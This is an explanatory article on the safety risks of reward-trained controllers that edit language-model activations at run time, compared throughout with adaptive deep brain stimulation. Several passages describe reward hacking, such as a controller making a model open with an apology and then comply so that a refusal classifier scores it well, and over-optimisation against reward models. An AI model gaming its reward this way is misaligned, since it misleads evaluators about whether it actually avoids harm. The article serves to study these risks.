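# Safety risks of learned controllers that change a model's activations while it runs

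## What is a learned activation controller, and why compare it with a brain stimulator?

A learned activation controller is a small program, usually a neural network, that changes the internal numbers of a larger neural network while the larger one runs. Engineers train the controller and leave the larger network, called the base model, unchanged. They use the controller to change the base model's behaviour, for example to make a language model refuse more harmful requests or answer more exam questions correctly.

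Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, built such a controller for Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Gemma writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each token, the controller, a two-layer network, takes in the list of numbers that Gemma has computed at one chosen depth. It scores about 16,000 candidate directions and adds a preset amount of the highest-scoring one to the list. Gemma then computes the token from the altered numbers. The controller learned which directions to pick by trial and error, with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Gemma's accuracy rose from 52.1% to 55.4%. Most of that gain came from answering in the right format. In a matched run, restricting Gemma's output to the letters A to D alone gave 55.2%, compared with 55.6% with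 the controller.

### Reading and changing activations

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A transformer, the design behind most language models, represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the result. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, which *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) defines as "the state that each attention and feed-forward block adds to".

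Because the stream is a sum, an engineer can add a term too. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that later layers process the extra term exactly as they process activations that arose naturally. This is why steering works, and also why it shifts any later computation that depends on the altered direction.

A direction added for this purpose is called a steering vector. According to Subramani's *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), the term first meant a vector that makes a frozen model write one particular sentence word for word. It now covers any direction that pushes the output towards a concept. The most common recipe, difference in means, averages the vectors for examples that have some property and subtracts the average for examples that lack it. Adding the result r at strength α changes an activation x to x + αr. *AxBench* (2025)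 traces this recipe back to 2016 work on image generators. In Subramani's early trials on a small GPT-2 model, the effect depended heavily on α. At strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, a vector pointing from positive to negative reviews did not change the sentence "the taste is excellent!" At 1.5, the model repeatedly wrote that the taste was bitter.

A probe reads activations without changing them. It is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, such as whether a request is harmful. Probes can be very simple. In the tool-calling work, researchers averaged the activations from two or three requests for each software tool, then predicted which tool a new request needed by finding the average closest to its activations.

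Cho and colleagues took their 16,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that represents activations in a form that is easier to interpret. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer vector z, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from z. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries of z at once. Each entry of z ends up with its own direction in activation space, called an SAE feature, which often matches a recognisable concept. However, some features mix unrelated concepts, and a controller cannot select a concept that the autoencoder did not learn.

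### The parts of a feedback loop

A thermostat is the standard example of feedback. A thermometer (the sensor) measures the room, a dial holds the target, and a controller compares the two and switches a heater (the actuator). The room is the controlled system, and the gap between target and measurement is the error. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that every practical loop faces disturbances, which act on the system from outside, like an open window, and measurement noise, which corrupts what the controller receives. A thermostat works in closed loop, while a heater on a timer, whose output is set in advance, works in open loop. Feedback is most useful, according to *Physical AI*, when the designer's model of the system is incomplete, and nobody has a complete model of how a language model works.

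In the Gemma controller, the sensor reads the residual stream at one layer, the actuator adds a feature at that same layer, and the controlled system is the rest of Gemma. The controller had a target only during training, in the form of a score. While the model is in use, the controller computes no error and receives no reward. It maps each activation vector to a feature and adds that feature, whether or not the answer is going well.

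### Reward, and what it stands in for

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring actions more likely. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a close relative of optimal control, in which an engineer looks for the actions that minimise a total cost. Reinforcement learning is attractive for steering because nobody has to know the right intervention. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), an external evaluator scores each finished response, and that score can guide a separate steering vector at every position even if the evaluator is a black box.

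The score is nearly always a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for what the designers want. The proxy is close to the goal for exam questions but not for safety. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Cho and colleagues rewarded their controller whenever a separate classifier labelled Gemma's reply a refusal. The designers want a model that doesn't help with harm, but the classifier detects text that looks like a refusal.

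Reward hacking means raising a proxy score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. For example, a controller might find a feature that makes Gemma open with an apology and then comply. Nobody has shown that this controller did so, but its evaluation could not have ruled it out, because the same classifier supplied the training reward and the test score. The measured refusal rate rose from 41.5% to 49.1%, and Cho and colleagues attribute part of the rise to optimisation against the evaluator.

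### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

Doctors have worked with a similar arrangement for more than a decade. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator, usually under the collarbone. Conventional DBS for Parkinson's disease is open loop: it delivers more than a hundred pulses a second at settings that stay constant between clinic visits. Adaptive DBS also records from the brain, and it starts or strengthens stimulation when a chosen signal rises. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a home thermostat. The usual signal is beta activity, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to be stronger in patients whose movement is more impaired. Beta activity serves as a biomarker, a measured stand-in for the patient's condition,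 but it is not known whether it helps cause the symptoms, according to *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Movement Disorders* (Meidahl, Tinkhauser and colleagues, 2017). The same paper explains that DBS has side effects such as impaired speech and psychiatric symptoms because pulses that block diseased signalling may also block healthy signalling in the same circuit.

So the engineers of these devices had to regulate a proxy inside a system they only partly understood, and the proxy might never reflect the side effects. Designers of activation controllers face the same combination of problems, and the parts of the two systems correspond fairly well.

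| Part of the loop | Adaptive DBS | Learned activation controller |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled system | The patient | The base model |
| Sensor | Electrode recording a biomarker | Probe, or the raw activations of a layer |
| Target | Biomarker level that the clinician sets | High proxy reward, present only in training |
| Controller | Algorithm in the implanted device | Small trained network |
| Actuator | Stimulating electrode | Edited layer |
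| Dose | Electrical charge, with its timing and location | Size or effect of the activation change |
| Supervisor | Clinician | Developer |

A learned controller differs from a brain stimulator in several ways, most of which make the developer's job easier. Brain signals in adaptive DBS measure about a millionth of a volt, and both the heartbeat and the stimulation itself contaminate them. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that a researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network, on as many inputs as she likes, with no laboratory work. These recordings have almost no measurement noise, though it can still be unclear what they mean. A developer can also copy a model, run the same prompt with and without the controller, and reset everything afterwards, which no clinician can do with a patient. Stimulators have charge limits because too much current injures the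 brain, but a model has no tissue to damage. Removing the controller restores the base model exactly, although it doesn't undo the consequences of anything the model wrote or did in the meantime.

Patients with brain stimulators are better supervised than language models with activation controllers. Marks and colleagues describe a clinician who sets the limits of the loop, reviews its logs and sees the patient regularly. Patients can also report symptoms, and they often have controls of their own. For example, people with one epilepsy implant can suspend stimulation by holding a magnet near it. Developers can ask a language model how it is working, but its answer lacks the independence of a patient's report because the model produces it from the same activations that the controller is editing.

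Published work does not take the comparison very far. Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025) write in the introduction to *Guiding Giants* that techniques for modulating brain signals without altering the nerves inspired the idea of changing a model's activations without altering its weights, but the controller they describe is ordinary machine learning. *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (2025) uses the phrase "in-silico microstimulation" for a different procedure, editing recorded brain data before a language model describes it. Nosrati and colleagues treat activation steering as a control problem, but they start from control theory rather than medicine.

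The comparison therefore suggests hypotheses to test and engineering practices to try. A side effect seen in patients is a reason to look for a similar effect in models, but only evidence from models can show that it occurs there. Both fields also study a system by intervening on it and observing what changes, and this method can mislead. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the exchange of ideas between neuroscience and machine learning, warns of "localization illusions", in which an intervention changes behaviour and leads researchers to credit the wrong part of the network.

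### Fixed steering, rule-based feedback and reward-trained control

"Steering" covers methods with quite different risks. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) tests three of them on OpenVLA, a robot model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The goal was to change how the arm moved, for example by raising its path, without disrupting the task. Each method acted on a set of ten neurons associated with motion.

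With fixed steering, the researchers held those neurons at a constant value throughout. In one task, putting a mug in a microwave, the arm rose so far that it hit the top of the oven. Across the tests, strong fixed steering cut task success from 71.4% with no steering to as little as 1.8%.

Rule-based feedback replaced the constant strength with a formula. At each step the program subtracted the arm's measured height from the target to get the error e, then set the strength to K_P·e + K_I·(sum of past errors) + K_D·(latest change in e), kept between 0 and 20. The three constants, called gains, determine how strongly the controller responds to the present error, the past errors and the latest change. This restored task success to nearly the unsteered level. The reward-trained controller learned to set the strengths from a reward that combined the desired motion with completing the task, and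 reached 73.9% task success when steering height and 76.1% when steering speed.

On those numbers, the reward-trained controller is the best of the three, but it is also the hardest to verify. A fixed vector is the same at every step, so a tester can examine the entire intervention before release. However, it keeps acting regardless of what the model is producing, and *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports text that degenerates into "Since Since Since". A feedback rule can overshoot or oscillate if its gains are badly chosen, but anyone can read the rule and see what quantity it regulates. Reward training produces a set of weights that doesn't show the controller's purpose in this way, and any mismatch between the score and what the designers intended becomes part of the controller.

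Training on reward and reacting at run time are separate design choices, and many systems do only one. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to find a single vector and then applies it unchanged, so a flaw in the reward can carry over to the vector even though the method has no feedback loop. Hegazy and colleagues' controller reacts at run time, reading activations at the end of the prompt to set the steering strength for the whole reply, but it was trained on prompts labelled harmful or harmless rather than on reward. Because the reading is taken before the reply begins, it resembles what Marks and colleagues call a predictive biomarker, a signal that guides the dose but isn't expected to respond to it.

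The word "feedback" in a title doesn't reliably mean that a controller measures the reply in progress, either. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same three-term formula from layer to layer, but its error is an average difference between two sets of example prompts.

### The case for control at run time

The usual alternative is to retrain the model, which takes far more computation and, as Nguyen and colleagues note, can damage fluency or performance on unrelated tasks. Training a controller took Cho and colleagues between half an hour and five and a half hours per run on one data-centre GPU. The finished controller added less than 4% to the model's parameter count and 8 to 9% to the computation needed to run it. The effects can be large. With the controller from *Guiding Giants*, Llama-3.1-8B refused 93% of the prompts in a test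 of toxic requests, up from 32%.

The controller leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a developer can switch it off and immediately have the original model back, or run different controllers on one model for different uses. The benefit Cho and colleagues value most is that their controller logs which feature it added at every token. An auditor can review that log, which would be impossible for a change spread over billions of weights. They concede that simpler steering methods can equal or beat theirs on accuracy with less computation, and that every new task or layer needs its own training run.

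## How do controllers learn from reward?

The reward is usually a single number, given after the base model finishes its answer, that doesn't show which intervention produced it. The controller has to learn from that number how to change individual activations. Researchers can train a network to choose the changes, or train one to predict the reward and then change the activations in whatever direction raises the prediction. They can also train the vectors added to the activations directly, without a network. The choice of method affects what a controller can react to and how easily people can check it afterwards.

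### Choosing one feature per token

At each new token, the controller that Cho and colleagues built for Gemma takes the residual stream vector x at one layer and replaces it with

x̃ = x + c·a·W_dec

W_dec is the sparse autoencoder's decoder matrix, and its roughly 16,000 rows are the feature directions. The vector a has a one for the chosen feature and zeros everywhere else, so a·W_dec is that feature's row. The number c sets the strength.

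In reinforcement learning, the network that scores the features is the policy. During training, the program converts the policy's scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a feature at random, so that it also tries lower-ranked features.

A policy like this can stop exploring early and settle on a handful of features. To prevent that, Cho and colleagues begin each reply with a small set of permitted features and add a feature to the set once it has become active in Gemma's own activations. This rule also means that the controller largely amplifies concepts already active in the reply.

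The researchers compute the strength c instead of having the policy learn it. They average the size of the feature's contribution over training examples that Gemma answers correctly, then hold c constant. They also tried three ways of adjusting the strength at every token, such as scaling it with the size of the activations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three cut accuracy from 55.7% to about 41%, well below the 54.6% that Gemma reaches without steering. They attribute the drop to the policy learning which features work at the strength used in training. An operator who changes the strength of a trained controller should therefore test it again from the beginning, even if the change looks like a reduction.

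The reward depends on the task:

| Benchmark | What it contains | What earns a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice exam questions | The correct option |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | Exactly the right number |
| BBQ | Questions that invite social stereotypes | The unbiased answer |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | An answer that a language model rates as close in meaning to the expected one |
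| HarmBench | Harmful requests | A reply that a classifier labels a refusal |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that look harmful | A reply that the same classifier does not label a refusal |

The last two rewards favor opposite behaviors, and a controller is trained separately for each task. A policy that made Gemma refuse every request would get a perfect score on HarmBench and zero on XSTest. Gemma writes only 32 tokens on both tests, so the classifier scores only the opening of a reply.

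### From a score to a better policy

Cho and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO uses a second network, the critic, which takes the same activation vector as input and predicts the reward. The advantage, A = r − V(x), measures how much the actual reward r exceeds the critic's prediction V(x). Training makes the chosen feature more likely in similar situations if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

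PPO also limits the size of each adjustment. If ρ is the feature's new probability divided by its old one, the algorithm maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the critic predicts 0.6, the policy picks a feature that had a 10% probability, and the answer is right. The advantage is 0.4, so the feature becomes more likely, but raising its probability beyond 12% brings no further benefit in that update. This slows the rate at which the controller changes during training. It places no limit on how far the finished controller can push the base model, and the reward has no term that penalises side effects. Only the constant c keeps the edits to a certain size.

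On a multiple-choice question, the policy chooses one feature and receives a score for that choice. In a mathematics solution, it adds a feature at every token, for up to 1,024 tokens, and all those choices share a single score of one or zero. A feature that did nothing useful therefore gets credit whenever the answer is correct. This mistaken credit should average out over enough solutions, but each training run covered only 4,000 examples.

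An accurate critic reduces this noise, and it might also help detect when steering spoils an answer while the model is in use. Cho and colleagues found mixed evidence for this second use. On the bias questions, the critic's predictions clearly separated answers that steering had corrected from answers it had spoiled. On MMLU, the predictions for the two groups were almost indistinguishable, and on XSTest they were partly reversed, with higher values for worse replies.

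### What one layer leaves out

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and the policy reads the vector from only one of them. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the full state of the system is the computation across all the layers, and they treat this vector as a practical substitute. They reasonably argue that a single layer's vector retains most of the information about the preceding text. However, it does not show what the other layers do with that information, including the later layers, where the policy's edits take effect.

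This controller also cannot directly observe its earlier edits. When a transformer layer draws on previous tokens, it uses the vectors that entered that layer, so a change made after layer 21 can reach layer 21 only through the word Gemma writes. If an edit distorts the later layers without changing the text, the controller cannot detect the distortion.

Cho and colleagues also built a version that intervenes at many layers. It raised the refusal rate on HarmBench to 87%, compared with 49% for the single-layer version. They still kept the single-layer version as their main one because its log is easier to interpret.

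Even that log can mislead, because the features' automatically generated labels predict their effects poorly. In one speed calculation, a feature labelled as emotional relationships led Gemma to the right answer. A feature labelled as mathematical expressions or equations appeared in ten solutions that steering spoiled and only one that it fixed. Reward training selects features for their effect on the score, so an auditor who reads the labels as the controller's reasons will often be wrong.

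### Setting ten neuron strengths in a robot

CTRL-STEER, the robot controller that Babu and colleagues tested on OpenVLA, has a much smaller set of options because its directions are fixed and it learns only how strongly to apply them.

The researchers first looked for neurons related to movement. Every neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. They passed each of these vectors through OpenVLA's output layer to find the words it promotes, then searched for neurons whose words were closest in meaning to "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward". Finally, they manually removed neurons with unrelated meanings and kept the ten best.

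At every time step, the controller receives

s_t = [a_t, Δa_t, α_(t−1), t/T]

Here a_t holds the activations of the ten neurons, Δa_t their change since the last step, α_(t−1) the ten strengths the controller last set, and t/T the fraction of the episode that has passed. The controller maps these 31 numbers to ten new strengths, one for each neuron, whereas the rule-based version applies one strength to all ten.

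Unlike the Gemma controller, the reward-trained controller takes its own last action as an input. It does not receive the arm's height or speed, which the rule-based controller measures. Its only information about the arm comes from ten activations that depend on the camera image. The simulator supplies the arm's real height as part of the reward, but only during training. If the arm drifted in a way that did not change those ten activations, the controller would not correct it.

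The reward at each step is

r_t = r_steer(t) + λ·r_task

The first term is the arm's current height or speed. The second is one if the robot completes the task and zero otherwise, and λ sets its weight. Babu and colleagues tried values of λ from 100 to 1,000. Controllers trained at these two extremes would have quite different priorities, despite having the same design and stated goals. As a rough calculation, an arm that stays one metre up for all 900 steps of an episode collects 900 points for height. If success is rewarded once, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, completing the task contributes a tenth of the total reward when λ = 100 and slightly more than half when λ = 1,000.

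Babu and colleagues first trained the policy on the steering signals that their rule-based controller produces, then refined it by practice in the simulator, separately for every task. When they started from random weights instead, task success fell from 75% to 65%, according to their main text. Their supplementary results for steering speed show a smaller drop, from 76% to 71% averaged over the four groups of tasks. By either figure, the controller that learned from scratch did no better than leaving OpenVLA unsteered, which gave 71.4%. The biggest loss came on long tasks with several stages, where success fell from 66.5% to 57%. A single success signal at the end also gives the least guidance about individual steps on long tasks.

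### Following the slope of a predicted reward

*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RE-Control. The method trains a network, the value function, to predict from the base model's hidden state how good the finished reply will be. While the model writes, a program nudges the hidden state in the direction that raises this prediction, so the method needs no policy.

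To produce the training data, the unsteered model writes several replies to each prompt, and the researchers save its hidden state at every token. A separate reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of replies, scores each complete reply. The value function V learns to make V(s_t) equal the reward at the last token. At earlier tokens, it learns to make V(s_t) equal V(s_(t+1)), the prediction one token later. The final score therefore influences the predictions at earlier tokens, and V learns to estimate the outcome from the first few words.

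At run time, the program starts with an edit u of zero and repeats the update

u ← u + α∇V(s + u)

a set number of times. The gradient ∇V is the direction in which the predicted reward rises fastest, and α is the step size. The program then adds u to the hidden state and the model chooses its next token.

In theory, the edits should maximise the expected reward minus a penalty on their total size, λ·Σ‖u‖². The running program keeps the edits small without computing this penalty. It takes a limited number of small steps, and both the number of steps and their size are chosen in advance using validation data.

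Kong and colleagues tested RE-Control on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with prompts from a widely used dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each reply with the one people had preferred in the dataset, and favoured the unsteered model's reply 57.6% of the time. Adding a fixed vector raised this to 64.3%, and RE-Control raised it to 75.6%. Generating the test replies took 0.85 hours with RE-Control, compared with 0.60 for the unsteered model and more than 30 for methods that score several candidate words at every step. Collecting the training data takes more resources. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) points out that the RE-Control work used 349,000 prompts from one dataset for this, with corresponding storage and training requirements.

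In these experiments, RE-Control edited only the output of the last layer, which is followed only by the step that converts it into word probabilities. An edit can therefore affect the model's later computation only by changing which word it writes next. Any side effect has to show up in the text, where a tester can look for it. Kong and colleagues suggest also editing the stored attention data that the model uses at every later token. That might work better, but side effects would no longer have to show up in the text.

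The value function has learned how replies turn out without edits. Each edit moves the hidden state away from the states it trained on, so the larger the edit, the less reason there is to trust the prediction that justified it. Kong and colleagues found this effect when they varied the size and number of steps. As the step size grew, the reward rose and then fell. As the number of steps grew, the reward rose, fell and rose again, while measures of coherence and variety dropped almost to zero. They describe this as over-optimisation of the reward.

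### Learning from preferences between replies

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, keep RE-Control's run-time procedure and change how the value function learns. People's preferences usually come as pairs, a preferred reply and a rejected one, but RE-Control trains on scores for single replies. Pref-CTRL adds a margin loss,

−log σ(V(s_pref) − V(s_rej))

where s_pref and s_rej are the final hidden states of the two replies and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between zero and one. The loss shrinks as V rates the preferred reply further above the rejected one. It never quite reaches zero, so it always rewards a slightly wider gap. A second loss, (V(s_gen) − V(s_pref))², keeps the value of the model's own reply close to the value of the preferred reply.

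With the margin loss alone, Vicuna-7B's average score from the reward model rose slightly on the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, from −5.41 to −5.36. On the same prompts, all three language models used as judges rated its replies lower than RE-Control's, with the largest drop from 85.4% to 82.5%. Ashrafi and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to over-optimisation and "reward hacking". The differences are small, but the pattern fits that explanation, because the reward model's score rose while the independent judges' ratings fell. Adding the second loss brought all three judges' ratings slightly above those for RE-Control.

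The improvement from the complete method varies a lot with the judge. On a dataset of Reddit questions and answers, a Llama judge preferred Vicuna's steered replies to the human ones 73.5% of the time, up from 66.8% with RE-Control. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the rate rose only from 53.5% to 53.7%, so a developer who used only the Llama judge would have reported a much larger improvement.

Pref-CTRL also takes 100 gradient steps for each edit, and Ashrafi and colleagues caution that the right number and size of steps may differ between domains. In RE-Control and its successor, these settings are the main way to control how strongly an edit changes the activations, so a setting that is safe for one kind of conversation may be too strong for another.

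### Training the vectors themselves

Reward can change a model's behaviour even when training adjusts very few parameters. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze every weight in a model and trained only one steering vector per layer, which the model adds to the residual stream at every token. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so the vectors contain about 131,000 numbers in total, or 0.0016% of the model's parameter count.

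The model attempted each mathematics problem several times. A solution earned a reward of one if it gave the right answer in the required box format, and zero otherwise. The algorithm compared each solution's reward with the average for the other attempts at the same problem and adjusted the vectors to make the better solutions more likely. This comparison replaces a critic, so the algorithm doesn't need a second network.

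A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 26.1% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 42.3% with the vectors, and 41.3% after reinforcement learning on all of its weights. The vectors matched or nearly matched full training on six of the seven models that Sinii and colleagues tested. On the seventh, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they achieved about 70% of the gain from full training.

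These vectors probably did not teach the models much new mathematics. The smallest Qwen model went from 0.9% to 57.5% on one benchmark, and so large a jump suggests it had been failing partly on format. Sinii and colleagues argue that if such a small change can recover the gains of full training, this supports the view that full training mainly amplifies abilities the model already has. This is still a safety concern because a base model also contains abilities that its developers have tried to suppress, and the same kind of training could amplify those if the reward favoured them.

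These vectors work in open loop, but they still show that a controller's size is a poor guide to what it can do. Cho and colleagues' policy and critic for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model contain 302 million parameters, more than two thousand times as many as the vectors. Size is therefore the wrong criterion for deciding which controllers to scrutinise.

Small controllers are easier to inspect. Sinii and colleagues compared each trained vector with the directions that stand for individual words in the model's output. In one Llama model, the vector at layer 17 pointed towards words about checking, such as "correctness" and "confirmation", and the vector at layer 30 pointed towards connecting words like "because" and "therefore". At layer 2 the closest matches were programming terms, which the researchers had not expected in a model trained on word problems. They note that this technique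 ignores what later layers do to the vector, so it is least reliable for the early layers.

### Labelled examples instead of reward

By contrast, Hegazy and colleagues trained the controller in *Guiding Giants* on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The controller learns from these labels whether to intervene or hold back. Its training doesn't use a score for the finished reply, so it cannot learn to produce text that merely satisfies a classifier.

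A controller trained on labels cannot discover a better intervention than the one its designers supplied, and it gets no signal when a steered reply turns out badly. Its mistakes come from familiar problems, either wrong labels or prompts unlike those in its training set. A tester can measure these mistakes by running the controller on new labelled prompts and counting the errors. For a reward-trained controller, there is no list of correct edits to compare with, so a tester can only judge the results, using a second measure of success that the controller has not trained on.

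### Brain stimulators trained by reinforcement learning

A medical controller that learns by trial and error could hurt a patient while it learns. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the field had dealt with this risk. Adaptive stimulators in patients followed simple threshold rules, which clinicians had to tune for each person. Researchers had also designed controllers that learned by reinforcement, but had tested them only on computer models of the brain regions involved. These models allow unlimited practice, which isn't possible with patients who come to the clinic only occasionally.

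Gao and colleagues moved from simulation to four patients with Parkinson's disease who had research stimulators. Their controller reads electrical activity near the electrodes and adjusts the amplitude of the pulses. It learned offline, from recordings of earlier sessions. These could come from sessions with other controllers or sessions in which the amplitude varied at random within a set range. After training, the researchers compressed the network so that it could respond quickly enough.

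At each monthly clinic visit, the team tested controllers on the patient and recorded what happened. Between visits, they trained new candidates on all the data so far, estimated how well each would perform, and selected the most promising ones to test at the next visit.

The aim was to use less energy than continuous stimulation while controlling symptoms equally well. As in any reinforcement learning problem, the controller maximises a total of the form r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly less than one, so that later rewards count a little less. The patient's condition is hard to measure. Beta activity is available at every moment, but the more meaningful measures (a test of slow movement, a tremor reading from a smartwatch and the patient's own rating from 1 to 10) arrived only once, at the end of a session. The Gemma controller has the same problem with long mathematics solutions.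 Gao and colleagues designed their estimation method to predict the end-of-session scores as well as beta activity.

Several safeguards reduced the risk to patients. The controller learned away from the patient and could change only the amplitude of the stimulation. It was also deterministic, so the same input always produced the same stimulation, which made its performance easier to demonstrate in the clinic. The researchers also trained a model of how brain signals respond to stimulation and ran each candidate controller on it. This estimation step filtered out weak candidates before anyone received stimulation from them.

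Gao and colleagues write that offline learning "guarantees the safety of the learning process". That is true of the learning, since no patient takes part in it, but the finished controller still has to act on a brain. The estimates used to judge the controller come from past sessions, so they are least reliable in situations those sessions did not contain.

In the clinic, the learned controllers managed symptoms as well as continuous stimulation did and used significantly less energy. The advance estimates also ranked the controllers accurately. This is good evidence that the approach can work in patients. However, the trial included only four people in supervised sessions, too few to reveal rare failures, and it did not test months of unsupervised use at home.

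Gao and colleagues' recordings included stimulation at many different amplitudes. RE-Control's value function also learns from recordings, but only of unsteered replies, so it has no data on what an intervention does. A developer could add that data by randomly editing the model's activations during some of the training replies. This experiment would carry little risk, since no patient is involved, and it would show whether the value function's predictions become more reliable for the larger edits, where RE-Control's text became incoherent.

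## What should the controller measure?

The controller that Gao and colleagues tested measures beta power, as most adaptive stimulators do. An electrode in the brain records the combined electrical activity of many nearby neurons, called the local field potential, and beta power is the strength of the beta rhythm in that recording. More than ten years of trials have tested how well a machine can control stimulation using this one imperfect signal. Designers of activation controllers also have to choose a signal, usually with much less evidence.

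### Beta power and the symptoms it misses

Researchers chose beta power partly because the electrode that stimulates can also record it, so the patient needs no second implant. Clinical findings also supported the choice. Little and Brown (2012), in *Brain Stimulation in Neurology and Psychiatry*, collected 20 studies of patients off their medication and found a clear beta peak in an average of 95% of patients or recording sites. Levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, and stimulation both lower beta power. With either treatment, patients whose beta power falls further tend to improve more in slowness and rigidity.

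Beta power is still a weak guide to how ill a patient is. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* that it explains about 17% to 20% of the variation in symptom severity across patients, a correlation of 0.41 to 0.45. They point out that this figure does not show how well beta power would work for adaptive stimulation, because a controller needs to know whether one patient is better or worse than a moment ago, and comparisons between patients do not measure that.

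The beta peak is also less common than the early studies suggested. ADAPT-PD, the largest trial so far, found raised activity on both sides of the brain in 65% of patients, and a study of 91 patients during surgery found it in only 47%. Koeglsperger and colleagues attribute the variation to different definitions of the beta band and to the surgery itself, which can suppress the signal for weeks.

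The most important symptom that beta power misses is tremor. Little and Brown report that beta activity falls just before a resting tremor begins, the opposite of its relationship with slowness and rigidity. *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming* (Leung, Simpson and Thyagarajan, 2025) reports that beta activity stays low while the tremor continues and that a separate rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles a second appears. A controller that follows beta power could therefore reduce stimulation just as the tremor starts. In *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease*, one of four patients returned to continuous stimulation because it suppressed tremor better. Beta power also has little consistent relationship with mood, thinking or sleep.

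### Two threshold rules on the same readings

Most devices turn beta power into a dose by comparing it with one or two thresholds. Little, Pogosyan and colleagues (2014) describe the single-threshold method in *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*. Their equipment filters the recording around the patient's beta peak, converts it to a running amplitude and smooths that over 400 milliseconds. When the amplitude rises above the threshold, stimulation increases to a preset voltage over a quarter of a second and stays there until the amplitude drops below the threshold.

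To keep beta power within a range, a dual-threshold controller raises stimulation a little when beta power is above the upper threshold, lowers it a little when beta power is below the lower one, and otherwise leaves it alone. Activation capping, a method for language models, similarly corrects an activation only when it leaves its normal range.

The table applies both rules to eight invented readings, on a scale where 0 is the patient's baseline and 10 is the peak. The single threshold is halfway up the range, and the dual thresholds are a fifth of the way from each end, following typical settings that Koeglsperger and colleagues describe. The dual-threshold controller starts at 2.0 milliamps and changes in steps of 0.2. For simplicity, the readings do not respond to the stimulation, although real ones would.

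| Reading | Beta power | Single threshold at 5 | Dual thresholds at 2 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Off | 2.0 mA |
| 2 | 6 | On | 2.0 mA |
| 3 | 9 | On | 2.2 mA |
| 4 | 7 | On | 2.2 mA |
| 5 | 4 | Off | 2.2 mA |
| 6 | 1 | Off | 2.0 mA |
| 7 | 6 | On | 2.0 mA |
| 8 | 3 | Off | 2.0 mA |

The single-threshold controller switches four times, while the dual-threshold controller makes two small changes. If interference from the heartbeat caused the seventh reading, the single-threshold controller delivers an unnecessary burst of stimulation, while the dual-threshold controller ignores the reading. If a tremor began at the sixth reading, when beta power was 1, both controllers give less stimulation than they did at the fourth reading, because neither rule can detect a tremor that doesn't show in beta power.

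In practice the two rules also work at different speeds. Single-threshold devices react within a few hundred milliseconds, fast enough to cut short a burst of beta activity. In ADAPT-PD, the dual-threshold mode updated every two and a half to five minutes, so it followed slower changes such as a dose of levodopa wearing off.

### What the trials found

Little and colleagues ran the first systematic test of adaptive stimulation in people in 2013. Eight patients received stimulation on one side of the brain for about ten minutes per condition, within a week of surgery. Raters who did not know which condition they were watching scored movement 50% better with adaptive stimulation than with none, and 27% better than with continuous stimulation. Adaptive stimulation was on for less than half the time. When the researchers instead switched stimulation on and off at random for almost the same total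 time, the raters saw very little benefit. The timing must therefore have mattered, and this comparison is still some of the best evidence that beta power is useful for control.

Meidahl and colleagues explain that the trial was limited because surgery itself temporarily relieves symptoms and the trial team had little time to find the best continuous settings for comparison. A follow-up treated both sides of the brain in four patients for up to two hours and found a 43% improvement over no stimulation, but it did not compare adaptive with continuous stimulation.

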